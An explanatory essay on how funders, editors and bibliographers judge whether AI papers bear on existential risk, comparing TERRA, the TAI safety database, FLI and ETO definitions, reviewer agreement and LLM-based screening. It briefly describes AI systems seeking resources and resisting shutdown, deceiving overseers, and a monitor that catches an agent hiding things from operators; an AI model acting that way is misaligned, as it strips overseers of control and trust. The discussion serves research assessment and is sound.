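# How to judge whether an AI research paper is relevant to existential risk, and why researchers disagree

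## What relevance to existential risk means, and who has to judge it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many researchers think artificial intelligence could cause such a loss, and a field has formed to prevent it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces that field from the conjectures of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, through the more mathematical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom in the 2000s, to the experiments that followed the rise of deep learning.

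Funders, editors and researchers often have to decide whether an AI paper is relevant to existential risk. The paper's own wording is a poor guide, partly because, according to Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), most work that might help avert an existential catastrophe also helps with smaller safety and ethics problems. Authors tend to explain their work in terms of those problems because they are more concrete.

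### What counts as existential, and how AI might cause it

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied the term "existential risk" to any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) sorted such outcomes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and is never rebuilt. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. Or it might reach maturity in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

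Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that this definition depends heavily on the meaning of "potential", which Ord deliberately leaves open. It could mean the value of the best future that people can still reach. It could also take account of how hard each future is to reach, for example by asking what humanity could expect if it followed the best possible policy. If a disaster left one good future possible but extremely unlikely, the disaster would count as existential on the second reading and arguably not on the first.

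Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be simpler, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that this leaves out cases that researchers care about just as much, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world permanently. She also notes that defining catastrophe by the value humanity actually loses is awkward, because people living under such a regime couldn't be sure it was permanent, and so couldn't be sure that a catastrophe had happened.

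These differences in definition change which papers count as relevant. For example, a study of whether AI surveillance makes dictatorships harder to overthrow is clearly relevant under Bostrom's or Greaves's definition. It is at best marginal under Critch and Krueger's, which covers only extinction because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a practical solution. It treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, each with its own probability, so a reviewer can say which endpoint a paper bears on. A disaster that kills millions but leaves civilisation able to recover is catastrophic, though not existential under any of these definitions.

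Writers on AI usually name four routes to such an outcome. The first is loss of control: an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Burden et al. recount Steve Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with nearly everything. Carlsmith's last premise is that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would itself be an existential catastrophe, so on this view nobody has to die for the outcome to count. The second route is misuse, in which the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. The third is conflict, which covers wars between states that AI makes more likely or more deadly, and races in which developers deploy systems before checking them. In the fourth, people might gradually hand over work and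 decisions until they can no longer regain their influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative* (2024) separates this slow kind of catastrophe from the sudden kind.

Some routes get more attention than others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the leading AI companies typically focus their capability tests on weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. A reader who has learnt the subject from those tests may well underrate a paper on a slower route.

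### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls a paper "relevant" may mean that it discusses existential risk, or that it is useful for reducing the risk even if it never mentions it. Sometimes they mean only that the paper is good, in that its methods support its claims. They may instead mean that it deserves priority, and should get the next unit of money or time ahead of other useful work. In the strict sense, relevance is a kind of usefulness, and a paper is relevant if its results could change the level of existential risk, or what people know or do about it.

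The answers to these questions can differ for the same paper. One example is *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which is under review at the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Earlier work had proved, within a particular framework, that any sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent must know enough about its environment for an outsider to rebuild an approximate model of that environment just by querying the agent. That proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see its whole environment. The new theorem drops both assumptions. The abstract does not mention risk, so the paper fails the "about" question, and a keyword search for "existential risk" would probably miss it. It could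 still be useful, because an overseer who can extract what an agent expects to happen has a better chance of spotting a dangerous plan. The paper's reviewers have to judge whether the proof holds, but whether the work deserves priority depends on how closely real systems fit the framework and what else the same mathematicians could be doing.

The label "safety" also doesn't show whether a paper is useful. Critch and Krueger observe that a technique from autonomous vehicles, for example, could improve existential safety if it generalises to much more capable systems. If it works on today's systems but fails on those, it could give developers a false sense of security.

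Some organisations judge a paper's relevance and its quality separately. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of working papers in economics and social science, first selects research that matters to global priorities and then has experts judge its quality, according to its *Global priorities* page. It also looks for separate measures of "research quality and usefulness", so a careful paper on a minor question could score well on quality but poorly on usefulness.

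### From useful to worth funding next

Funders in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good, usually judge a problem's priority by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the quantitative version, importance is the good that comes from solving one per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a one per cent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. The product of the three is the good that one more dollar does.

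The importance of a risk depends on how many people it threatens, how badly, and how likely it is, which Bostrom calls scope, severity and probability. For existential risk, scope and severity are enormous. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Greaves cautions that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be bad on anything like this scale, and that the answer depends partly on whether the absence of people who would otherwise have lived counts as a loss. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic cannot use it to rank papers, because it multiplies the value of every paper that bears on the risk by the same huge number. Probabilities are more useful for telling papers apart, and estimates of them change. Transformer's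 *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. On his new estimate, further alignment research could reduce extinction risk by at most eight percentage points.

Tractability is how much progress more work would bring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he expects current strategies to be enough. Weeks earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at Anthropic, evhub (2025) had agreed that most current language models are pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The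 two accept much the same evidence about present systems but disagree about whether the hard part has arrived yet. Extra research adds little if alignment is easy, because developers will manage without it, or if alignment is close to impossible, because the research will fail. The case for funding is therefore strongest when the difficulty is somewhere in between.

Neglectedness depends on how much others already spend. A $100,000 grant adds 10% to the budget of a field that spends $1 million a year, but 0.1% to that of a field that spends $100 million. If researchers take up the most promising projects first, the smaller field will usually have better ones left. Jason Matheny, whom Critch and Krueger quote, explained in 2007 that extinction risks are market failures and should be expected to attract too little money, because a person who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit in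 return. The same reasoning applies within a field. The Alignment Journal's founders chose to start with foundational theory because researchers commonly complain that machine-learning conferences serve it badly. However, an empty area is only weak evidence of opportunity, because others may have looked there and found nothing.

A paper's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another group would have published the same theorem six months later, the paper only makes the result available six months sooner. That matters a great deal if developers need the result that year, but hardly at all otherwise. Critch and Krueger kept research directions on their list even where people seemed likely to pursue them for unrelated reasons. That makes sense for a map of useful work, but a funder would want to know what the extra money adds.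 AI systems now complicate the comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the task. Eight hours is a short time for research, and public benchmarks already measure these failures. Even so, a human-written paper offering another fix for such a problem may add little to what an agent would soon have found.

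### Who has to judge, and what mistakes cost them

Bibliographers have to judge the relevance of thousands of papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected alignment writing and, as a baseline, 1,679 articles from adjacent areas and 1,000 from unrelated ones, along with 28,259 shorter pieces from the forum LessWrong. It reported that alignment research grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. Any such estimate of growth depends on where the compilers draw the line between alignment and adjacent areas. Misclassifying one paper wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but over thousands of papers, a lenient rule makes the field look bigger than it is and might persuade a donor that an area already has enough people. A strict rule hides useful papers from anyone who relies on the list, and few readers will notice that they are missing.

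Grantmakers usually judge a proposal before any paper exists. If they fund an irrelevant project, they lose the money and the work another applicant would have done with it. Turning down a useful project does little harm if another funder supports it, but otherwise the project may never happen. Sometimes grantmakers judge a process for choosing papers instead of a particular project, as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did when it paid for the first year of the Alignment Journal.

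Fellowships such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Chen and colleagues did their work, give newcomers a mentor and some months of support. Their selectors read a paper mainly as evidence about its author. An applicant's first paper may have no bearing on existential risk and still show the skills needed for useful work, so a selector who insists on relevance may send a good researcher into another field for years. But admitting someone who won't do useful work uses up a mentor's time and a place another applicant wanted.

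The editors of *The Alignment Journal* state that "mere relevance" is insufficient. The journal began in 2026 by inviting selected authors to submit papers, and announced in October that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its statement of scope sets out three main criteria: correctness, insight and value. To be correct, a paper must make claims that are worthy of belief and give serious caveats the prominence they deserve. To offer insight, it must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a better benchmark score does not do by itself. To meet the value criterion, it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors also want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted.

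The Alignment Journal is also unlikely, for now, to review work on the societal impacts or governance of AI. An economist might have a sound estimate of how quickly AI systems are taking over AI research, one that would change government policy on existential risk, and still have her paper rejected. The rejection would reflect the journal's scope and its pool of reviewers. The founders' value criterion is whether researchers need the paper now. They never claimed to measure a paper's effects on the world, and in the journal's first announcement they warned against excessive certainty about its long-term impact outside the field.

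For a young journal, accepting a weak paper is a more visible mistake than rejecting a good one. Jess Riedel, a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, wrote that publishing in fields with less objective criteria was "a bit perilous" for a new mathematical or technical journal, and that even a slight perception of softness could hurt it at the start. Researchers can still post a good paper online after the journal rejects it, but according to the journal, deep expert review of work posted online often reaches only the most popular papers.

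Researchers choosing a project stake a year or more of work on this judgement. Garriga-Alonso has saved himself years of redundant work if he is right about current strategies, but if evhub is right, the field has lost an experienced person with the hard part still to come. Critch and Krueger wrote for researchers making this choice. They described how each of twenty-nine research directions might help and what harm it might do, but declined to rank them, so readers still have to compare the directions themselves.

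## Choosing a test of relevance

People who compile lists of several thousand papers can't work out how each one would affect the level of risk, so they write down a rule and apply it, usually to the title and abstract alone. Four published rules are detailed enough to compare. Most of them use a criterion that is easier to check than usefulness, such as the paper's subject or its authors' motive. The choice of rule matters a good deal for forecasting and economics, which some of the rules exclude almost entirely.

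### Four published rules

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a bibliography run by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It covers asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) explain that its volunteers count a publication as relevant if it deals explicitly with how likely an existential or global catastrophic risk is, what its effects would be, or how people might manage it. TERRA defines an existential risk as one that would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and a global catastrophic risk as one that would kill at least about 10 million people. The rule includes an estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone but excludes a study of the rocks left by an ancient impact. It also includes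 philosophy that bears on these risks, such as work on the value of the future lives that prevention would save.

A paper can satisfy the rule without using the words "existential risk", but the search that selects papers for volunteers nearly requires them. Volunteers see only papers found by searching Scopus, a database made up mainly of journal articles, for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "existential threat". The search also finds a paper if one of a shorter set of phrases appears in its reference list. The theorem about agents and world models, whose abstract does not mention risk, would reach a volunteer only that way. The definition of "existential" also affects which papers are included. CSER says in its notes on risk categories that the project isn't focusing on totalitarian rule. A study of AI surveillance and permanent dictatorship therefore has no natural place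 in TERRA, though Bostrom's definition plainly covers it.

Jess Riedel, now a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, and Angelica Deibel compiled a narrower list, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), partly to help donors assess organisations that work on AI safety. It concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. To be included, a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI turn out well, and must add something of substance on that challenge. The list excludes papers that their authors would probably have written without that concern. A paper need not mention TAI, because the compilers wanted to find researchers at institutions where the subject would seem too strange to mention. It need not be peer reviewed either, and forecasting and governance count alongside technical work.

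The clause about motive keeps the list short. Riedel explained that the compilers couldn't include every paper relevant to TAI safety because there were far too many. A paper's absence from the database therefore doesn't mean that they thought it useless.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* comes closest to testing usefulness. It covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of the research that might prevent it. It also covers technical research that could, if it succeeded, help bring the risk down to extremely low levels. Several of its examples count only under certain conditions. Verification, which means proving that a system will behave in a certain way, counts only to the extent that it helps people analyse whether the system might cause an existential catastrophe in new situations. Mathematical theory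 about advanced systems has a similar condition, so the world-models theorem could qualify if it helps an overseer predict dangerous behaviour.

Other work qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to generalise it and use it to reduce existential risk. The institute's examples include preventing collisions between self-driving cars and making AI systems more competent in general. Two groups could publish nearly identical papers, and only the group with a plan would have done existential safety research. The definition contains no standard for coherence. A grantmaker can ask an applicant about the plan, but a bibliographer with only an abstract usually can't judge it unless the authors have published something like an X-Risk Sheet, a set of answers about how their work might lower existential risk.

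The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tracks AI research. It defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and the monitoring of systems after release, and it doesn't depend on catastrophe.

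ETO calls this definition broad by design, but it is narrow in ways that matter for existential risk. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article about how AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government doesn't qualify. This rule most affects research on two of the four usual routes to catastrophe, gradual loss of human influence and war between states. ETO also excludes research agendas and polls of researchers, which probably rules out Critch and Krueger's survey of research directions. Policy research is less likely to qualify because it mostly concerns other people's incentives to build safer systems. ETO tells its labellers to assume that an article doesn't qualify if its relevance to AI is unclear.

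### Three papers, four verdicts

Three real papers, one each from machine learning, forecasting and economics, show how far apart these rules are.

The first is Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's work on verifying neural networks. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a network misidentify it. Wong and Kolter compute a region that contains every output the network could produce when an image is altered by up to a set small amount. If the correct answer scores highest everywhere in that region, no alteration within that limit can make the network misidentify the image.

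The second is *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which polled people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are now paid to do.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) presents a theoretical economic model in which existential risk rises as an economy develops dangerous technologies, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances of survival in the long run.

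The verdicts for the TAI safety database below are the compilers' own. The others come from applying each rule's wording to the paper.

| Paper | TERRA | TAI safety database | Future of Life Institute | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter on verification | Out: it isn't about a catastrophe | Borderline: Riedel added it but expected to drop it | Only so far as it helps people foresee catastrophic behaviour | In: robustness to adversarial inputs |
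| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey | Out: it is about the automation of tasks | In | Out on its own: it forecasts when, without analysing how a catastrophe would happen | Out: a poll, with no direct bearing on how systems behave |
| Aschenbrenner's growth model | In: it is explicitly about existential risk and its management | Out | Out: AI is only one of several dangers in view | Out: it is about economies, not AI systems |

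No paper clearly passes more than one rule. The growth model also passes TERRA largely because of its framing. The economist discussed earlier has a sound estimate of how quickly AI systems are taking over AI research, but her paper fails TERRA if she doesn't discuss catastrophe. It fails ETO's definition because its effect on safety is indirect, and it probably fails the Future of Life Institute's unless she connects her estimate to a way AI could cause a catastrophe. Only the TAI safety database would readily include it, and only if the compilers could tell that concern about TAI had motivated her.

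### An argument about motive

The compilers' difficulty with motive became apparent within a day of the database's release, in comments on 22 and 23 December 2020 under the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* announcement. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thanked them for the list but objected that it favoured large organisations such as DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

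Steinhardt's first evidence was a pair of papers on making image recognition more robust, both published in the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database contained AugMix but not the paper on common corruptions and perturbations, which had four times as many citations. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind. The same pattern appeared in work on verification. The compilers had included Aditi Raghunathan's work with Steinhardt but left out Wong and Kolter's paper and Jeremy Cohen's on randomised smoothing, another way to guarantee robustness. Steinhardt thought the bias would hurt junior PhD students most, and said he was biased about some of the people he named.

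Riedel answered that the list was biased towards safety organisations of any size. He and Deibel found papers by writing to those organisations and checking the references of review articles, and the small organisations tended to reply. They had no easy way to track researchers outside these organisations, which he agreed was unfair. He conceded less about the rule itself. He thought the Hendrycks papers would have appeared even if nobody did research for the sake of TAI safety. He added them for the time being, along with Wong's and Cohen's, but guessed that they would be removed at the next year's review because the motivation behind them was too near-term.

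Steinhardt replied that by that standard, about half of the DeepMind papers should be dropped too, since they covered almost identical topics and some followed up Wong's paper. Riedel said he would drop most of them.

That resolved the inconsistency, at least in principle. But Steinhardt's more basic worry was that anyone who has to judge motive will rely on branding, and so give the benefit of the doubt to authors from an organisation known for safety. Riedel accepted that this could happen. He explained that by "motivated" he meant that the topic was unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results eventually, not that the authors were altruistic.

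This test differs from the one the compilers published. The published rule excludes a paper if its authors would have written it even without any concern for TAI. Under Riedel's explanation, a paper could still qualify if its authors only wanted more reliable image classifiers, as long as the topic was promising enough. Riedel's version comes much closer to measuring relevance, but it is much harder for a non-expert to apply.

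Steinhardt then posed a hypothetical in which a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, had worked on verification and made little impression on academics. He expected that the database would reliably have included their papers. In reality, verification had become a busy academic subject because Wong and Kolter's paper and Raghunathan's had shown promising ways forward. This seemed strictly better to Steinhardt than the MIRI case, yet these were the papers in danger of removal. Riedel replied that the MIRI papers shouldn't have qualified either. He admitted that MIRI would have spelled out a connection to TAI safety, which would have made one easier for him to see, or might have tricked him into seeing more of a connection than there was.

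Much of Riedel's defence was about workload. Steinhardt suggested following citation trails and looking through authors' web pages, but Riedel and Deibel had tried both and found too few new papers per hour. Steinhardt also wanted the list to include early papers that had opened up a productive line of research. Riedel agreed that an ideal database would include them, but as a layman he couldn't tell from the abstracts that the two verification papers were notable. The database was a side project, and he paid Deibel $20 an hour out of his own money. Software could fill in a paper's bibliographic details with a click or two. Dealing with each author and classifying each paper was the laborious part, according to the discussion of Riedel and Deibel's post on LessWrong.

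Steinhardt and the compilers never agreed on a better rule. He thought the compilers needed another criterion for these judgement calls, but he didn't have one that would be quick to use. They also disagreed about which papers were building towards TAI safety, and he suspected that this was a disagreement in principle.

The two also disagreed about what it means for a paper to make a difference. Steinhardt agreed that a paper deserves less excitement if someone else would soon have published the same thing, but saw little connection between this and the motive for writing it. He was right to separate them, because a paper written purely out of concern about TAI may have almost no counterfactual impact if another safety group was about to publish the result, while one written for ordinary reasons may bring a useful method forward by years. Steinhardt guessed that papers similar to Hendrycks's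 would have appeared within three years anyway, and thought it unreasonable to demand a longer lead than that.

### How far readers agree

People can disagree about relevance even when the rule is clear, and TERRA shows how much. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 publications, and 2,313 of these had been judged relevant by at least one person. At least two people had seen each of 5,961 publications, so Shackelford and colleagues could measure how often readers agreed.

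Each publication received an agreement score, which was 100% if all or none of its readers called it relevant and 50% if they split evenly. The average score was 87% across all 5,961 publications, but only 56% across the 1,722 that at least one reader had called relevant.

Much of the gap comes from how the second group is selected. Suppose two people screen 100 papers. They both reject 85, both accept 5, and disagree on the other 10. The 90 papers they agree on score 100% and the other 10 score 50%, so the average is 95%. If we keep only the 15 papers that at least one person accepted, we remove all 85 shared rejections but none of the disagreements. The average then drops to 67%, even though neither person has changed a verdict.

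The same thing happened in TERRA. Of its 5,961 publications, 4,239 got no votes for relevance, so each automatically scored 100% for agreement. The other 1,722 averaged 56%, which brings the overall average to 87%. That overall figure overstates agreement, because a search for words like "apocalypse" and "doom" returns many publications that anyone would reject. The 56% understates it by leaving out every case in which readers agreed to reject a publication. It is still the more useful figure for borderline papers, and it isn't reassuring, since a paper that one reader called relevant typically had about one other reader who called it irrelevant.

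The instructions affected the scores too. Shackelford and colleagues asked people to skip papers they were uncertain about, which probably raised agreement. They also asked people to lean towards including a paper if they were ambivalent, which probably added some cases where only one person voted a paper relevant.

A compiler also has to decide how many votes are enough. TERRA lists every publication with at least one vote for relevance and puts those with the biggest margin of "relevant" over "irrelevant" votes at the top. Only 628 of the 5,961 publications had two or more votes for relevance, so requiring two would shrink this part of the bibliography from 1,722 entries to 628.

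Agreement was highest for publications on biotechnology, at 74%, and was also significantly above the 56% average for those on AI. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some risks may define the field more clearly than others, or may be bigger, but they warn that their volunteers were not a random sample of researchers. The result for AI is probably less encouraging than it looks, because TERRA's search finds papers that use the language of catastrophe, and its AI category is meant for publications about superintelligence. Readers who agree about those might still disagree about whether a verification method or a labour-market study is relevant.

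### Crowd workers and language models

Screening by hand is slow, so compilers have long tried to automate some of it. Shackelford and colleagues trained a small neural network on the volunteers' verdicts, using the first 200 words of each abstract. In its most inclusive setting, the network found about 96% of the relevant papers (its recall), but only 24% of the papers it picked were relevant (its precision). In its strictest setting, both figures were about 50%. CSER's *Machine Learning* page advises users to choose a setting based on how much time they have and whether they would rather miss relevant papers or read irrelevant ones.

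ETO also used a trained classifier, but built its labels differently. CSET's staff annotated some articles by hand. Analysts then wrote rough automatic rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with at least 74% precision on a development set. They used these rules to label a larger collection of articles. ETO trained its classifier on that collection, then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes similar classifiers for cybersecurity, chip design and the development of large language models. ETO warns that its counts of AI safety papers are estimates, and that readers mainly concerned with longer-term dangers may have a different body of work in mind.

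Riedel and Deibel's verdicts later became a test for language models. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collected eleven labelling tasks of the kind people usually give to research assistants. One was to decide whether a paper counts as TAI safety research, using the database's criteria and 50 labelled examples. Five crowd workers labelled each of 100 papers, and their most common answer was used. The language models labelled the full set of 1,639 papers.

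The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, scored 0.656. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the two possible labels. A perfect labeller would score 1. Giving every paper the more common label would score 0.344, which implies that the labels were split roughly 52 to 48, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The crowd workers therefore did only moderately better than chance, even though they had written instructions, examples and permission to search the internet. GPT-3's lead over them could easily be luck, because they labelled only 100 papers. GPT-2, a far smaller and older model, scored 0.612.

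Alex and colleagues attributed the workers' difficulty to a lack of expertise in AI safety. That was surely part of it, but the answer key also had problems. Riedel wrote in the dataset's documentation that he and Deibel had invented the criteria, that these were subjective, and that they had undoubtedly made mistakes in applying them. Some of the 50 examples have questionable labels. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), which estimates how often cosmic disasters sterilise planets, has the label "TAI safety research". *Thread: Circuits* (2020), an attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network in detail, does not, though interpretability is now a standard part of the field. A worker who understood the criteria perfectly would have lost marks on cases like these. The RAFT scores therefore measure how well people and models could imitate two particular compilers,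 rather than how well they could recognise useful research.

The models of 2021 are now out of date, and by 2026 compilers were using newer ones to do all the classification. One project that year gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Such a count depends on the prompt as much as the older counts depended on their volunteers. This prompt put fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate classes from safety, whereas ETO counts at least fairness and explainability as safety, so the two methods would give quite different results for the same conferences.

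The model also found an uneven spread of topics, with 657 papers on interpretability, 26 on policy and governance, and 8 on strategy and forecasting. Forecasters and economists rarely send their work to these conferences, so a donor shouldn't conclude from the last count that hardly anyone does such work.

Someone new to the field built another database in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude models. He began with about 350 AI safety papers, gathered roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read and summarise those it classified with high confidence as being about safety. The database ended up with close to 4,000 papers, most of which he thought weren't substantive. Because he searched by citation, it probably misses useful research that doesn't cite the AI safety literature, such as most papers on automation that economists write for other economists.

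Using a single model with a single prompt removes the disagreement between readers, which is an advantage over TERRA's 51 volunteers, but it repeats any mistake in the prompt across every paper. It also doesn't settle what counts as relevant. The conference count's team would have liked to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but didn't because they found that language models did this poorly and that even human judgements could contradict one another.

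### Which rule suits which user

TERRA's rule suits someone reviewing what researchers have written about existential risk. Such a reviewer should read every paper with even one vote for relevance, since a higher threshold would exclude many papers just because readers disagreed about them. They should also search beyond Scopus, which leaves out many books. The rule works poorly for someone looking for technical methods, because people who write about those methods often have no reason to mention extinction.

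For a donor comparing safety organisations, Riedel and Deibel's clause about motive makes more sense than Steinhardt acknowledged. The donor wants to know what each organisation adds, and a paper that any computer science department would have produced is weak evidence of that. The clause is harmful when the donor wants to find individual researchers to support, because the compilers were most likely to miss those without a well-known employer.

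Grantmakers and fellowship selectors who deal with technical work can use the Future of Life Institute's definition, mainly because they can ask applicants for the coherent plan it requires. Riedel, a volunteer with thousands of papers, had a fair excuse in his workload, but a committee with fifty proposals and access to experts does not. The committee should still avoid rewarding fluency, since an applicant who has spent years around safety researchers will find it easier to write a convincing plan than an outsider with an equally useful method.

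ETO's definition suits a government analyst who wants to know which countries and institutions publish on making AI systems reliable, and whether that work is growing. The total is a poor measure of how much work addresses existential risk, because the definition includes many papers on bias in ordinary software and excludes most studies of how AI might change the balance of power between states.

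None of the four tests helps much in judging a single paper in economics or forecasting. Their compilers designed them to sort many papers quickly, and indirect effects are the first thing a quick sort misses. A reviewer who has an afternoon for one such paper can do better by working out who would act differently because of the result, and whether that would make a catastrophe less likely.

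## Tracing how a result could reduce the risk

A path to impact is the chain of steps by which a paper's result would reduce risk. To write one down, a reviewer has to name the result, who would use it, what they would do differently, and which failure would become less likely.

Suppose a paper's result is a cheap monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity and raises an alarm when the agent is about to hide something from its operators. Its users would be the safety team at a large AI company, who currently only read samples of the agent's output. They would also run the monitor during testing and hold back any system that repeatedly set it off. The company would then be less likely to release a system that was concealing its aims, which is one way people could lose control of AI.

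Authors usually describe their result and, if they mention existential risk at all, name a danger. They tend to leave out the steps between the two, including who would use the result, even though it can't reduce the risk unless someone uses it.

Sometimes the first user of a result is another researcher. Critch and Krueger allow for this by separating the final step by which a research direction could reduce existential risk from the help it could give to other research. For transparency research, the final step is that a developer looks inside a powerful system before release and can tell whether it is misaligned. The theorem about agents and world models is more steps away from reducing risk, because someone would have to turn it into a tool for questioning real agents before an overseer could use it. A reviewer should write out those extra steps instead of stopping at "improves our understanding".

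### The fifteen questions on an X-Risk Sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turns this sort of tracing into a questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers, called an X-Risk Sheet. Seven of the fifteen questions need a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick. Each tick counts against the paper, though no single answer settles whether the paper is relevant.

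In Question 1, authors explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, and are encouraged to anticipate objections and say what would change their minds. Question 2 covers the hazards or failures the work affects directly, such as deceptive AI, weaponised AI or a totalitarian regime that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Question 3 covers diffuse effects, which change the risk through general conditions such as safety culture, costs or regulation. For Question 4, authors describe a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, is highly beneficial in some other way. The word "sudden" doesn't suit research on how people might gradually lose their influence, so researchers in that area have to use the second option.

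The next four questions are checkboxes that help a reader judge whether the work will still matter once advanced systems exist. Authors tick question 5 if their findings are fragile, for instance because they rest on strong theoretical assumptions or have not been tested on leading models. They tick question 6 if no practical system could ever do the task much better than people do, since human-level AI might then solve the problem anyway and make today's work redundant. They tick question 7 if the method depends on hand-designed features or reliable human supervision. They tick question 8 if the method greatly reduces performance or profit, because companies in a race will probably drop such methods unless the law requires them.

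Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In question 9, authors explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general abilities. In question 10, they describe how it could speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer. The next four questions are boxes on whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study (11), whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency (12), whether general intelligence or education strongly predicts the skill in people (13), and whether the safety gain accompanies or results from better capabilities (14). Question 15 is for anything else.

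The sheet has no question about who will use the result, so an author can fill it in without naming anyone who would act differently because of the result.

### A completed sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples. One covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which made image classifiers harder to fool by training them on images with the most damaging small changes an attacker could find.

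Several more steps connect this to existential risk. Developers often train AI on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and a powerful system may find behaviour that scores well on the proxy but nobody wanted. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare such a system to an attacker who can see every flaw in the proxy. A technique that makes classifiers more robust to attackers might therefore make proxies more robust too. If a system with power over many lives pursued a more robust proxy, it would be less likely to exploit the proxy's flaws with catastrophic results.

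The technique depends on a mathematical measure of how far one image is from another, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the sheet that this measure may not be useful for proxies. This is the weakest step, and they hope researchers will find a suitable replacement. They also list diffuse effects: the paper gave the field a metric to work towards, and it could make monitoring tools harder to trick.

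They tick two boxes. One is question 6, presumably because tiny alterations to an image hardly ever fool people. The other is question 8, because adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train, and most companies that classify images don't use it. Yet in question 9 the same loss of accuracy counts in the paper's favour, as evidence that the technique doesn't advance general capabilities. The two answers are consistent, but the loss of accuracy that makes this sort of technique harmless to publish also makes companies reluctant to adopt it.

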